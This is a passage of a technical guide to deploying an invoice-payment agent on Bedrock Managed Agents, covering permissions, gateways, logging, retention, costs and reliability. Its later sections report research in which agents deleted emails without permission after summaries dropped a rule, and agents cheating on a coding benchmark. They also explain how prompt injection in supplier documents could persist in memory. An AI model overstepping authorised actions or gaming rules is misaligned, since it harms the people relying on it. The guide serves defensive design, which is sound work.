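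IAM can't enforce the £5,000 limit because it only controls whether the agent may call the payment function. The amount is in the data sent to the function, so IAM applies the same rule to a £50 payment and a £50,000 one. IAM policies can include conditions on, for example, the time of a request or the network it comes from, but they can't check whether a manager has approved an invoice.

The table compares IAM with the payment function and a tool gateway, which is software that inspects tool calls before it passes them on.

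| Limit | IAM | Payment function | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices but not payroll | Yes, if the files are on AWS | No | Only for requests sent through the gateway |
| Propose payments but not approve them | Yes | Can reject proposals without a valid approval | Yes, if approval is a tool behind the gateway |
| Pay no more than £5,000 | No | Yes | Yes, if the tool call includes the amount |
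| Pay only after approval | No | Yes | Possibly, with a rule about the order of calls |
| Stay below a daily total | No | Yes, with a shared running total | Depends on what its rules can count |

A limit on each payment isn't enough. An agent could pay a £12,000 invoice in three parts of £4,000, especially if a supplier's document suggested instalments, so the function should add up what the company has already paid on each invoice. If the company also wants a daily limit, all the agent's sessions have to share one running total. The function must check and update that total in a single step, or two sessions could both read the same remaining £1,000 and both spend it.

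In OpenAI's Agents API, the company's own application carries out the agent's function calls, using the application's permissions. If the application runs as an administrator, the narrow identity AWS gave the agent doesn't limit those calls. Bedrock Managed Agents may handle functions the same way, so the company should restrict the application's role too.

The person who sets up an agent can also give it too much power. AWS's full-access policy for AgentCore lets its holder assign any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in the name. If one of those roles gives access to payroll files, a developer who holds the policy but can't open the files could assign the role to an agent and have the agent read them. AWS describes this rule for AgentCore, not for Managed Agents, but an administrator should check who can assign which roles in both.

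### Checking tool calls at a gateway

A check inside the payment function protects only payments, so a company with dozens of tools may prefer to keep its rules in one place. Agents can reach their tools through AgentCore Gateway, which has a feature called Policy that intercepts every tool call, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). Teams write a rule in ordinary language, and the service converts it to Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) stresses that these controls operate outside the agent's code, so the agent can't override them.

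The conversion needs checking. For example, "No payments above £5,000" might become a rule that compares a number with 5,000 and ignores the currency. A payment of 4,900 Kuwaiti dinars, worth well over £10,000, would then be allowed. Someone who understands the payment process should read the converted rule and try it with amounts just above and below the limit.

A rule about a single tool call also can't check whether an approval came first. AWS has since added rules about the order of an agent's actions, written in a new open-source language called Dogwood, according to AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. A company could use one to block the payment tool until the approval tool has run, but the rule must also check that the manager said yes. The team should also test whether the gateway still recognises the sequence after a two-day pause. The payment function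 avoids both problems because it looks up the approval itself.

HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of the AWS announcement, describes per-user caps on requests, tokens and connection time. These caps would stop an agent that looked up the same purchase order thousands of times, but two wrong payments would probably stay well within them.

The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. An agent with a command line might contact a supplier's system directly, so the company should keep that system's password at the gateway and block other outgoing connections from the sandbox. AWS says customers of Managed Agents can use AgentCore's authorization features, but its product page doesn't explain how to route the Codex harness through the gateway. A team can test its set-up by asking the agent to make a harmless call that a rule forbids.

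AgentCore payments, another preview feature, lets agents buy access to APIs, web content and the services of other agents. AWS built it with Coinbase and Stripe. Despite its name, it isn't a system for paying supplier invoices.

### What the logs show

CloudTrail is AWS's log of activity in a customer's account. An entry for a payment shows which identity called the payment function, when, from what network address, and whether AWS allowed the call. It won't show the amount, so the function should record that separately.

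CloudTrail also leaves out some activity by default. It records changes to the account, such as a new permission for the agent's role, but not each file the agent reads or each function it calls. An administrator should turn on logging for these actions, which AWS calls data events, before the agent handles real invoices, because a company can't recover entries that were never logged if a payment is later disputed.

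AgentCore's tracing dashboards show each stage of an agent's workflow and the path the agent took, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Documentation*. In AgentCore's own harness, AWS traces every action automatically.

In April, Amazon promised that every agent in Managed Agents would log every action. The product page is less definite. It lists observability among the wider AgentCore capabilities that customers can use as they run more agents. The invoice team should run one invoice and check whether all 40 model calls and their tool results are logged without extra set-up.

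Even complete logs can't show why the model acted as it did. Suppose the agent proposes paying £4,100 on an invoice when the contract price is £3,900. CloudTrail can show that the agent read the contract, and the trace may show that the correct price was in the prompt. But the logs would look the same whether the model treated the extra £200 as freight or took the figure from the wrong line.

Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't settle the question either, because the model writes the explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not match what produced the proposal. Requiring the agent to list the documents and figures behind every proposal is more useful. A reviewer can check these against the originals to see whether £4,100 is the right amount, which is usually what an auditor needs to know.

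Traces may contain sensitive information. If they include tool results, an engineer who can't open the contracts might be able to read their prices in the trace. The company should restrict access to traces as carefully as access to the documents.

### The controls AWS previewed in December

AWS announced more controls for agents at re:Invent on 1 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* describes them, drawing on Amazon's news briefing and Kelly's (2026) live coverage, *AWS re:Invent 2026*.

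IAM for Agents gives every agent and subagent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. A company checking the statements of 12 suppliers, for example, could let each subagent open only one supplier's files. Since Managed Agents already gives each agent an identity, separate identities for subagents may be the main addition. But KBY Technologies couldn't establish how the new identities will relate to customers' existing roles and policies. It also warned that an agent with a broad role still has broad access, whatever its identity.

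Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which is separate from AgentCore Gateway, lets a company set a dollar limit on model use for a user, a group or a role. Once spending reaches the limit, the gateway blocks further requests before they reach a model. CloudTrail records every change to a limit. The service is in gated preview, so customers can't turn it on themselves.

This limit applies to the company's AI bill, so it would not prevent the agent from transferring £5,000 with a model call that costs a few pence. It could also stop the agent partway through a task, for instance after it has paid a supplier but before it has updated the ledger. Each response shows how much of the budget is left, so the application could avoid starting work on an invoice that the agent might not be able to finish.

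AWS Greenlight checks agents' behaviour against rules that a company writes in ordinary language. The service turns these into formal rules, then uses automated reasoning, which proves statements by mathematical logic, to show that agents will stay within them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that companies would need to test each rule only once, because a proof covers every situation, while ordinary tests cover only those somebody thought to try.

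That is an advantage for rules that a computer can state exactly, such as "the amount must equal the approved amount". The proof can't show that the company chose the right rule or that the manager approved the right invoice. A rule such as "Never share confidential data" is harder because the system first has to determine what counts as confidential. Greenlight starts with basic rules against data sharing and privilege escalation, in which a program obtains more permissions than it should have. It also reads a company's policies and procedures and recommends further rules. If the written policy still gives last year's payment limit, Greenlight may recommend a rule with the wrong limit and would then enforce it.

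It isn't clear whether any of these controls covers Bedrock Managed Agents. To do so, Bedrock Gateway would have to count the model calls that the managed harness makes, and Greenlight would have to check the agent's actions before they take effect. Until AWS confirms that they do, the invoice company should rely on IAM and the checks in its payment function.

### What "inside your AWS environment" means

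The OpenAI models on Bedrock run on infrastructure that AWS manages for its customers, so this phrase doesn't mean that everything happens in the company's own AWS account. Customers can connect to the models through PrivateLink, which keeps the traffic off the public internet, but the invoices still leave the company's account for processing.

The location of the sandbox is less certain. AgentCore supplies it by default, and AWS's documentation of AgentCore's permissions suggests two possible arrangements. In one, AgentCore places only network connections in the customer's private network, and the computer appears to run on AWS's side. In the other, which AWS introduced in August 2026, AgentCore creates virtual machines and disks in the customer's own account.

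AWS doesn't say on its product page which arrangement Managed Agents uses. The first seems more likely, because AgentCore normally runs each session in its own small virtual machine. A company that needs the sandbox in its own account should get written confirmation from AWS, then run a test to check that the virtual machine appears there. AWS also doesn't say where the saved session is stored.

Data may also be processed in another region, because Bedrock offers versions of some models that can send requests to several AWS regions within the United States or around the world. OpenAI advises customers with location requirements to check every possible destination, not just the region in the web address they use. Choosing an AWS region doesn't give customers OpenAI's own data residency commitments, so the relevant terms are AWS's.

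Whether data stays in AWS depends on the tools the agent uses. Joe Inzerillo of Salesforce says in a testimonial on the product page that with the service "data never leaves AWS", but if the invoice agent sends a supplier's tax number to an outside credit-checking service, that number leaves AWS even if the model and sandbox run there.

Under a design called zero operator access, AWS staff have no technical means of logging in to the computers that handle model calls behind Bedrock's Mantle address, or of reading customer data there. OpenAI describes this protection for the systems that run the model but doesn't guarantee it for an agent's sandbox, saved session or logs, so a company should ask about each of these.

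OpenAI doesn't receive the content of requests or responses under Bedrock's `default` and `none` retention modes. For GPT-6 Astra, Amazon also says that customer data isn't used for training and that customers don't have to agree to share it with OpenAI. These statements are about model calls on Bedrock, and the jointly developed agent service probably follows the same rule because its model calls run there too. AWS doesn't say on the product page whether OpenAI can see anything else from a managed session, such as error reports from the harness.

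### How long Bedrock keeps prompts and answers

Bedrock's retention mode controls whether AWS stores what customers send to a model and what the model returns. Administrators can set it for an account or a project.

| | `default` | `none` |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | AWS keeps them for 30 days unless the request turns storage off | AWS rejects requests to store them |
| Background mode | Available through Mantle | Unavailable |
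| Content flagged by abuse filters | AWS keeps it for up to 30 days for some OpenAI models | AWS doesn't store it, apart from the exception for child sexual abuse material |
| Content shared with OpenAI | None | None |

The 30-day period for flagged content comes from a version of OpenAI's Bedrock guide with a July 2026 feature list. The current version refers customers to AWS for the rules on each model.

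A developer can turn off storage for one request by setting `store: false`, but AWS may still keep some data. For example, an abuse filter might flag a chemical company's invoice because it lists a restricted substance. In `default` mode, AWS could then keep the invoice for automated abuse detection.

Customers need AWS's permission to use `none` with models that normally require retention. According to the July guide, they should contact their AWS account manager, and AWS decides for each account and model. After approval, `none` should appear among the model's allowed modes, but the customer still has to select it.

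Images that appear to contain child sexual abuse material are an exception. AWS may move the flagged input or output out of the zero-operator-access system, store and review it, and report it to national authorities. A scanned invoice is an image, so a false alarm is possible, though it should be very rare.

### Keeping state without keeping data

With retention set to `none`, the Responses API can't store the invoice conversation during the two-day wait, so the company has to save the history itself and resend it with call 21. The model provider keeps no copy, but the company has to protect the history it saved and eventually delete it.

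A managed session needs stored data because the service has to keep the conversation somewhere while the session waits. It might still work with Bedrock's retention set to `none`. In January 2026, the Codex harness was resending the full history with every model call, so it didn't need stored responses. If Managed Agents does something similar, AWS could store nothing from the model calls and still keep the whole conversation in the session.

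An administrator who saw `none` in the Bedrock settings might then wrongly conclude that AWS had no copy of the invoices. AWS might instead not allow managed agents in accounts with this setting. A company with a strict retention policy can check by trying to create a session in a test project set to `none`. If AWS accepts it, the company can leave the session for a day and then ask the agent about an invoice from earlier in the conversation. A correct answer would mean the service had kept the information somewhere.

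AWS's product page gives no retention period or deletion procedure for Managed Agents. The features it describes require the service to store at least the conversation and whatever the agent remembers from it, and the service probably stores files too. AWS says that in AgentCore's own harness, files and memories can remain after the virtual machine expires and is replaced. If Managed Agents uses the same storage, shutting down the sandbox would not delete the invoices.

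Deleting a session may not delete everything. If a self-employed supplier asks the company to erase their home address, the address could be in the saved conversation, a spreadsheet, the agent's memory and a trace, as well as the company's own database. Before using real invoices, the team can give the agent a made-up address, delete the session and search each place for it. The team should also ask AWS how long it keeps backups, since a customer can't test that.

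The company may have to keep some of the same information for tax purposes. It can copy the invoice, the approval and the proof of payment to its accounting records before it deletes the session, so it shouldn't have to keep 90,000 tokens of agent history for years.

Encryption may give customers some control over the data that remains. AgentCore lets them use their own encryption keys for some resources, including the rules that Policy enforces. If a company could do the same for managed sessions, it could make the stored data unreadable by disabling the key. It would need a separate key for each group of sessions it might want to erase, because disabling a shared key would also block access to the invoices still waiting for approval.

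The limits of OpenAI's Agents API are clearer. According to the documentation OpenAI published at the September 2026 launch, the API stores data only in the US and doesn't offer zero data retention. This is true even if customers provide their own sandbox, because OpenAI still keeps the session on its servers. Customers can delete sessions and the files the agent has published.

OpenAI may change these terms during the beta, so a company should check them again before sending any documents. Under the September terms, a German company that must keep its invoices in the European Union couldn't use the Agents API for them. Bedrock Managed Agents might be suitable, but only if AWS offers it in a European region and confirms that the model calls, saved sessions and sandbox all stay there.

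## Estimating what an agent costs

With GPT-6 Astra, the invoice agent would cost about $4.55 per invoice, nearly all of it for the text the model reads and writes. This estimate assumes that AWS adds no charge for Bedrock Managed Agents itself.

### What AWS bills for

AWS had published no fee for Bedrock Managed Agents by early December 2026, and its product page gives no prices. AWS may not charge a fee, since two similar services don't have one. OpenAI charges only for tokens and tools when customers use its Agents API. Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock also has no separate fee, according to the Japanese news page oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), so customers pay only for the Claude models and AWS resources their agents use. Matt Wood of AWS told Haranas in September that managed agents would have a "very, very low marginal cost", but gave no figures.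 A company can run a few test invoices and check its AWS bill for an unfamiliar line, though AWS could still introduce a fee when the preview ends.

The other charges probably follow AWS's ordinary prices. AWS charges one rate for the model's input tokens and a higher one for its output tokens, which include its reasoning. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists separate rates for the sandbox, tool connections, stored memories and logs of agents on AgentCore. AWS doesn't say whether Managed Agents customers pay the same rates, but AgentCore supplies the computers their agents use by default.

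OpenAI says that Bedrock's prices in commercial regions match its own for equivalent services. When OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models on 30 July, Bedrock's prices fell by the same percentages that day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Model use also counts towards AWS spending commitments, so a company that would otherwise fall short of its commitment may in effect pay for the invoice agent with money it already owes AWS.

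The price also depends on where the company lets AWS process its requests. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 price list, gives $10 per million input tokens for processing anywhere in the world and $11 for processing restricted to one region or to the United States. In Europe, AWS listed only the worldwide option. The estimates below use the $10 price.

### How the input adds up

An agent's input grows much faster than its task because each call includes everything from the earlier ones. Suppose a session starts with S tokens and each call adds k more. The first call sends S tokens, the second S + k, the third S + 2k, and the last of n calls S + (n − 1)k. Together they send:

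nS + kn(n − 1)/2

For the invoice agent, S is 10,000, k is 2,000 and n is 40. The starting text accounts for 40 × 10,000 = 400,000 tokens, and the growing history accounts for 2,000 × 40 × 39 / 2 = 1,560,000. The total is 1.96 million tokens, although the last call sends only 88,000.

The number of calls, n, matters most because the formula squares it. An agent that takes 80 calls instead of 40 sends 7.12 million tokens, more than three and a half times as many, so a cheaper model can save less than expected if it takes more steps. The number of invoices also predicts the bill poorly if some need far more calls than others. Le Fil IA's *Gérer les coûts d'Amazon Bedrock de bout en bout* (2026), a summary of AWS's cost advice, recommends measuring real token use rather than relying on published averages.

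At $10 per million tokens, the invoice agent's input would cost $19.60 without any discount.

### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching discounts text that the model has recently processed. It suits agents well because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end.

Of the 1.96 million input tokens, 88,000 are new and 1,872,000 repeat earlier text. With a 90% discount on the repeated tokens, the input costs as much as 88,000 + 187,200 = 275,200 full-price tokens, or $2.75.

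The cache lasts at least 30 minutes by default and will probably have expired by the time the manager replies two days later. Call 21 then processes 48,000 old tokens again at full price, which raises the full-price total to 318,400 tokens, or $3.18.

AWS also charges for writing text to the cache, at $12.50 per million tokens for Astra, 1.25 times the normal input price. In *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted OpenAI's description of this charge and complained that it didn't make clear whether the charge replaces the normal price or is added to it. AWS's rule of thumb suggests that it replaces the normal price. *Introducing explicit prompt caching for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, says caching saves money once reads make up roughly 20% of the tokens that pass through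 the cache. The break-even point is about 22% if the write price replaces the input price, but would be about 58% if customers paid both.

| Input for one invoice | Equivalent full-price tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | 1,960,000 | $19.60 |
| 90% discount on repeated text | 275,200 | $2.75 |
| Cache expires during the two-day wait | 318,400 | $3.18 |
| Cache expires, and writes cost 1.25 times the normal price | 352,400 | $3.52 |

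The last row is the most realistic for this agent. It assumes that the agent writes all new text to the cache and that the cache doesn't expire during any other pause.

These savings are easy to lose. OpenAI looks for cached text that matches the beginning of the new prompt, so anything that changes should go near the end. If the company's software puts the current time at the top of every prompt, nothing after it will match. The company could then pay the write price for all 1.96 million tokens, or $24.50, which is more than it would pay without caching.

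A company that writes its own loop should also check where the cached section ends. OpenAI's automatic setting ends it at the latest eligible user message, but most of an agent's new text comes from tools. If only the first 10,000 tokens were cached, the input would cost about $16. Developers can set the boundaries themselves and check the `cached_tokens` count in each response. In a managed session, the harness presumably sets the boundaries, but a team should still compare the cached and uncached tokens on its bill.

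### The bill for one invoice

The table adds the other costs. The amounts are assumed for a hypothetical task, and the AgentCore rates are those AWS listed in early December.

| Item | Assumption | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written to the cache | 136,000 tokens, including 48,000 written again after the wait | $12.50 per million | $1.70 |
| Text read from the cache | 1,824,000 tokens | $1 per million | $1.82 |
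| Model output | 500 tokens per call, 20,000 in all | $50 per million | $1.00 |
| Sandbox | 20 minutes with 2 GB of memory, of which one processor works for 2 minutes | $0.1276 per processor-hour and $0.0169 per GB-hour | $0.02 |
| Tool gateway, rule checks and logs | 39 tool calls, each with one rule check, and 8 MB of logs | $0.005 per 1,000 calls, $0.025 per 1,000 checks and $0.50 per GB of logs | Under $0.01 |
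| Bedrock Managed Agents fee | None | None published | $0 |
| **Total** | | | **About $4.55** |

If the company needs the model calls to stay in one region or within the United States, the total rises to about $5.

Output is the least certain of the large costs. If the model reasons at length before each tool call and produces 2,000 tokens each time, output alone will cost $4. A team can find the real figure by running the agent on 20 or 30 typical invoices, including some difficult ones.

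Web searches can increase tool charges. AgentCore includes 5,000 searches a month, then charges $7 per 1,000. Ten searches per invoice would add 7 cents once the free ones run out. Long-term memory costs $0.75 a month per 1,000 stored records and $0.50 per 1,000 retrievals. Data services outside AWS charge separately, and a single supplier credit check could cost more than everything in the table.

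The estimate assumes that the sandbox shuts down during the two-day wait. If a small AgentCore machine stayed on, AWS would stop charging for the processor while it was idle and would take back idle memory after two minutes. The minimum memory charge, for 128 MB, would come to about 10 cents over two days.

AgentCore also offers full virtual servers in the customer's own account, which AWS charges for until someone stops them. AWS's example server has eight processors and costs $0.289 an hour plus a 12% management fee. Leaving it on for the two-day wait would cost $15.54, more than three times the rest of the bill for the invoice.

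Using a cheaper model saves the company more than it could save on tools or logs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a promotional price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The same 40 calls would cost about $1.80 at that price. AWS guaranteed that price only until 21 November, so a team should check the current one before budgeting.

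### What a managed session still charges for

In a managed session, the company's application no longer resends the history, but the harness still has to send the model all 50,000 tokens for call 21. The customer presumably pays for those tokens, as customers of OpenAI's Agents API do. If the cache has expired, that prompt costs about 63 cents.

A developer who counts only the 90,000 tokens in the finished session will therefore greatly underestimate the bill. The harness may also add its own instructions and tool definitions to each prompt. If these came to 8,000 tokens, they would add about 50 cents per invoice.

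Wood's "very low marginal cost" best describes an agent that is waiting. Such an agent costs almost nothing if it has no computer running, but it has to reread its history when someone wakes it. If the history is 200,000 tokens long and the cache has expired, even a one-line question costs about $2.50. A company that asks an agent something every morning for years would pay this each time, unless it shortened the history.

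Caching cuts the price of repeated context by 90%, but the cost still compounds, at a tenth of the rate. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) is wrong to say that, with this discount, repeated context "doesn't compound cost as you scale". At Astra's price and without a long wait, the cached text costs $1.87 for 40 calls and $6.95 for 80.

### Compaction and subagents

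Compaction, which replaces old text with a summary, makes later calls cheaper because they no longer repeat the full history. The saving is greatest when a session holds several tasks. Suppose the company processes invoices one after another in the same session, without compaction. After three invoices the history reaches 270,000 tokens, and the first call for the fourth pushes the prompt above 272,000. Above that size, AWS doubles Astra's input price and charges $75 per million output tokens instead of $50. The fourth invoice would cost about $36, even with caching.

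If the harness first reduced the history to a 5,000-token summary, the fourth invoice would cost about $5. Making the summary would add roughly 50 cents, assuming the old text was still in the cache and AWS billed the summary as ordinary output. Compaction also changes the beginning of the prompt, so AWS bills the new version at the write price, and frequent compaction could cancel much of the saving. Running each invoice in its own session is cheaper still.

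Subagents can reduce or increase the bill. Suppose an agent has to check 12 suppliers and needs ten calls for each. One agent making all 120 calls would send 15.5 million input tokens. If 12 subagents each started with 10,000 tokens and made ten calls, they would send 2.3 million in all, because none would reread the other suppliers' records. With caching, the input cost would fall by less, from about $18 to $6, and the main agent's calls would reduce the saving further.

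The calculation changes if the subagents need the same material. If 12 subagents each read a 50,000-token contract, the customer may pay for those tokens 12 times, and again if the main agent reads the contract to check their reports. OpenAI suggests telling the model when to use subagents, so that it uses the extra tokens only where they improve the result. For the invoice agent, subagents would probably add cost without improving the result.

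### Recognising and stopping a runaway bill

The total bill is a poor warning sign, because it also rises when the company simply processes more invoices. The cost of each completed invoice is more useful. If it doubles, the team can look for these causes:

- The agent makes many more calls than usual or repeats the same lookup.
- The share of cached tokens drops, perhaps because somebody changed the beginning of the prompt.
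- Prompts keep getting longer, possibly because one session is handling several invoices.
- Output rises sharply after a change of model or reasoning effort.
- A sandbox keeps running while the agent waits for a person.

A limit on calls is the simplest protection. If the company's own loop stops after 60 calls and asks a person for help, a difficult invoice costs at most about $7.70 under the same assumptions. In a managed session, the provider makes the calls, so the application has to monitor the session and cancel any turn that runs too long. A separate limit on simultaneous subagents stops one agent from starting dozens at once, but it doesn't limit how long each subagent works.

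AWS Budgets, the usual tool for tracking cloud spending, is too slow for this job on its own. It sends alerts but doesn't block spending, as the training company KodeKloud points out. AWS can attribute model costs to the user or role that made each call, but the figures arrive 24 to 48 hours later. An agent stuck in a loop, sending a 200,000-token prompt every 30 seconds, would cost about $720 a day, even with caching. An AWS customer might lose more than $1,400 before seeing which agent was responsible.

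KodeKloud describes a faster method. The customer logs every model call and counts the tokens, and an alarm starts a small program that denies the responsible role further access. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* combines a similar cut-off with alerts at several levels and labels that assign spending to teams. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale*, another repost from AWS, describes near-real-time limits that Jamf, a maker of Apple device management software, built for its engineers. These limits don't interrupt active sessions, which avoids leaving work half done. But a runaway agent is an active session too, so the company would still need a limit on each task.

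These methods work for ordinary Bedrock calls. AWS doesn't say whether a managed agent's calls appear under the agent's own role, or whether removing that role's access stops the harness from calling the model. A team can test the cut-off by giving an agent a long, harmless task, triggering the cut-off halfway through and checking that the token count stops rising. The team would also need to check that the sandbox has stopped, because blocking model calls doesn't necessarily shut it down.

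## Testing whether the agent is reliable

Searches in early December 2026 found no independent evaluation of Bedrock Managed Agents and no named company using it in production. A company with the invoice task will therefore have to run its own tests of the agent. Research on similar agents gives a fairly good idea of what to test.

### What customers have reported

In February, OpenAI promised reliable multi-step work, but the endorsements from Box and Salesforce include no results to support this. Salesforce is also hardly a neutral customer. In his testimonial on the AWS product page, Joe Inzerillo says Salesforce has worked closely with AWS and OpenAI for years, and he suggests combining the service with a Salesforce product.

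Ciridae's figures for the related Agents API (a score up from 0.71 to 0.85, and delays cut to a quarter) are hard to interpret. OpenAI's launch post doesn't specify what the tasks were, how many there were, what the score measures or which models Ciridae used before and after. If the score is the share of tasks passed, the improvement could easily be chance if Ciridae ran 20 tasks, since it would amount to only about three more passed, but probably not if it ran 200.

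### How small errors add up

Suppose each of the invoice agent's 40 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and nobody corrects the errors. The chance that all 40 succeed is 0.99^40, or 67%, so about one invoice in three would go wrong. At 99.9% per step, the agent would get 96% of invoices right. To get 99% right, it could make only about one error in 4,000 steps.

If the agent catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%. Some mistakes are easy to catch, such as a total that doesn't match the purchase order. A wrong bank account number is harder to catch because it looks much like a right one.

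The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. In practice they often cluster. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake on 90% of invoices, but the other 10% are bad scans on which it gets one step in ten wrong. The average error rate is still 1% per step, yet the agent completes about 90% of invoices correctly instead of 67%. All the failures come from bad scans, so the company could send those scans to a clerk.

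Errors can also cluster within a single invoice. If the agent picks the wrong purchase order in call 3, its later comparisons may all be wrong but agree with each other, which makes the mistake harder to catch.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining tasks, so retrying a failed task would often have been useless.

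### Why a long time horizon isn't enough

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it expects the agent to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

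An agent that succeeds half the time can't be trusted with payments, even if its 27-hour horizon is far longer than the half hour a clerk might need to check the invoice. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, a rate that would still leave 200 failures in every 1,000 invoices. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

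METR's tasks also differ from invoice work. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. A time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run or whether it can resume after two days.

The number of hours is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the same uncertainty applies to the November figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

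The performance of OpenAI's own agents depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, far below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Results vary so much within one company that neither figure can predict how an agent will do on supplier invoices.

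### Rules that disappear from summaries

When the harness summarises a long session, the agent can lose exact details. Researchers have found that summaries also tend to drop the rules for doing the task, even when they keep the task itself.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. They ran 100 sessions and had the history summarised once it passed 100,000 tokens. Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing without permission. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

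Under a very similar rule, the invoice agent may propose a payment but has to wait for a manager. However, the email agent used gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight OpenAI model, so the 30% figure shouldn't be applied directly to GPT-6 Astra.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied stronger models on long research and programming tasks. They varied how much text could accumulate before it was summarized, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and ran each task twice at each setting. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed.

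Summaries were worse at preserving rules. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate an existing program and were forbidden to copy it, use the internet, or base their code on the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone.

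An agent can therefore keep producing good results after it has lost a rule, so a test that checks only the results won't reveal the loss. Salle and colleagues couldn't attribute the cheating they saw to a lost rule, because the cheating began before the first summary. The email experiment is better evidence that losing a rule causes harm, since the unauthorised deletions began only after the summary.

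Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy. A small model read the user's messages, copied any lasting rules to a separate list and attached the list to each summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules. In tests with two possible answers, agents with the list chose the one that followed the rule at least 93% of the time, compared with about 54% without it.

The invoice company can get some of the same benefit by putting the approval rule in the agent's permanent instructions. In the harness that Salle and colleagues used, these instructions remained after each summary, but the anti-cheating rules were in an ordinary message and could disappear. The Codex harness may work the same way, but the company should test whether it does.

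Keeping the full history can also reduce accuracy. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking summaries, cites earlier research in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the context grew, even though all the necessary information was still there. This is another reason to give each invoice its own session.

### False information that stays in memory

Summaries can also make a guess look like a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes how a model may include its own plan in a summary and later be unable to tell it from information it got through its tools. For example, the agent might plan to treat an extra £200 as freight until it can check the contract. If the summary contains only "£200 is freight", the agent has no reason to check the contract. Most of the 29 sets of summary-writing instructions surveyed in the paper ask for decisions and next steps, so the problem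 is probably common.

The proposed defence splits a summary into separate entries. A second model looks for the source of each entry in the tool results and the previous summary, and the software deletes entries that contain only plans or interpretations. A company could likewise store each fact in an agent's memory with its source and date.

This defence wouldn't catch a false claim in a supplier's document. If a fraudulent invoice lists a new bank account, the claim would pass the check because it did come from a document the agent read. A document can also contain text that looks like an instruction to the agent, a trick known as prompt injection. If the agent has lasting memory, the effect may continue in later sessions in which the agent never opens the document.

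The company needs to limit what a document can change. A separate model call with no access to tools could read each invoice and pass on only the number, date, amount and other fields in fixed formats. This leaves little room for a hidden instruction, though the agent would still need a safe way to read any notes it has to interpret. Facts about bank accounts, payment limits and approvals should come only from records that authorised employees maintain. If the company later discovers that a supplier is fraudulent, the stored sources would let it find and delete everything the agent remembered from that supplier's documents.

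### When a team of agents overlooks a problem

Subagents add another risk, because each may assume that another is responsible for a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both.

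The researchers ran each model and arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, programs built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The difference was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company can't assume that a stronger model will make a safer team, or that a model whose teams did well on one task will do well on another.

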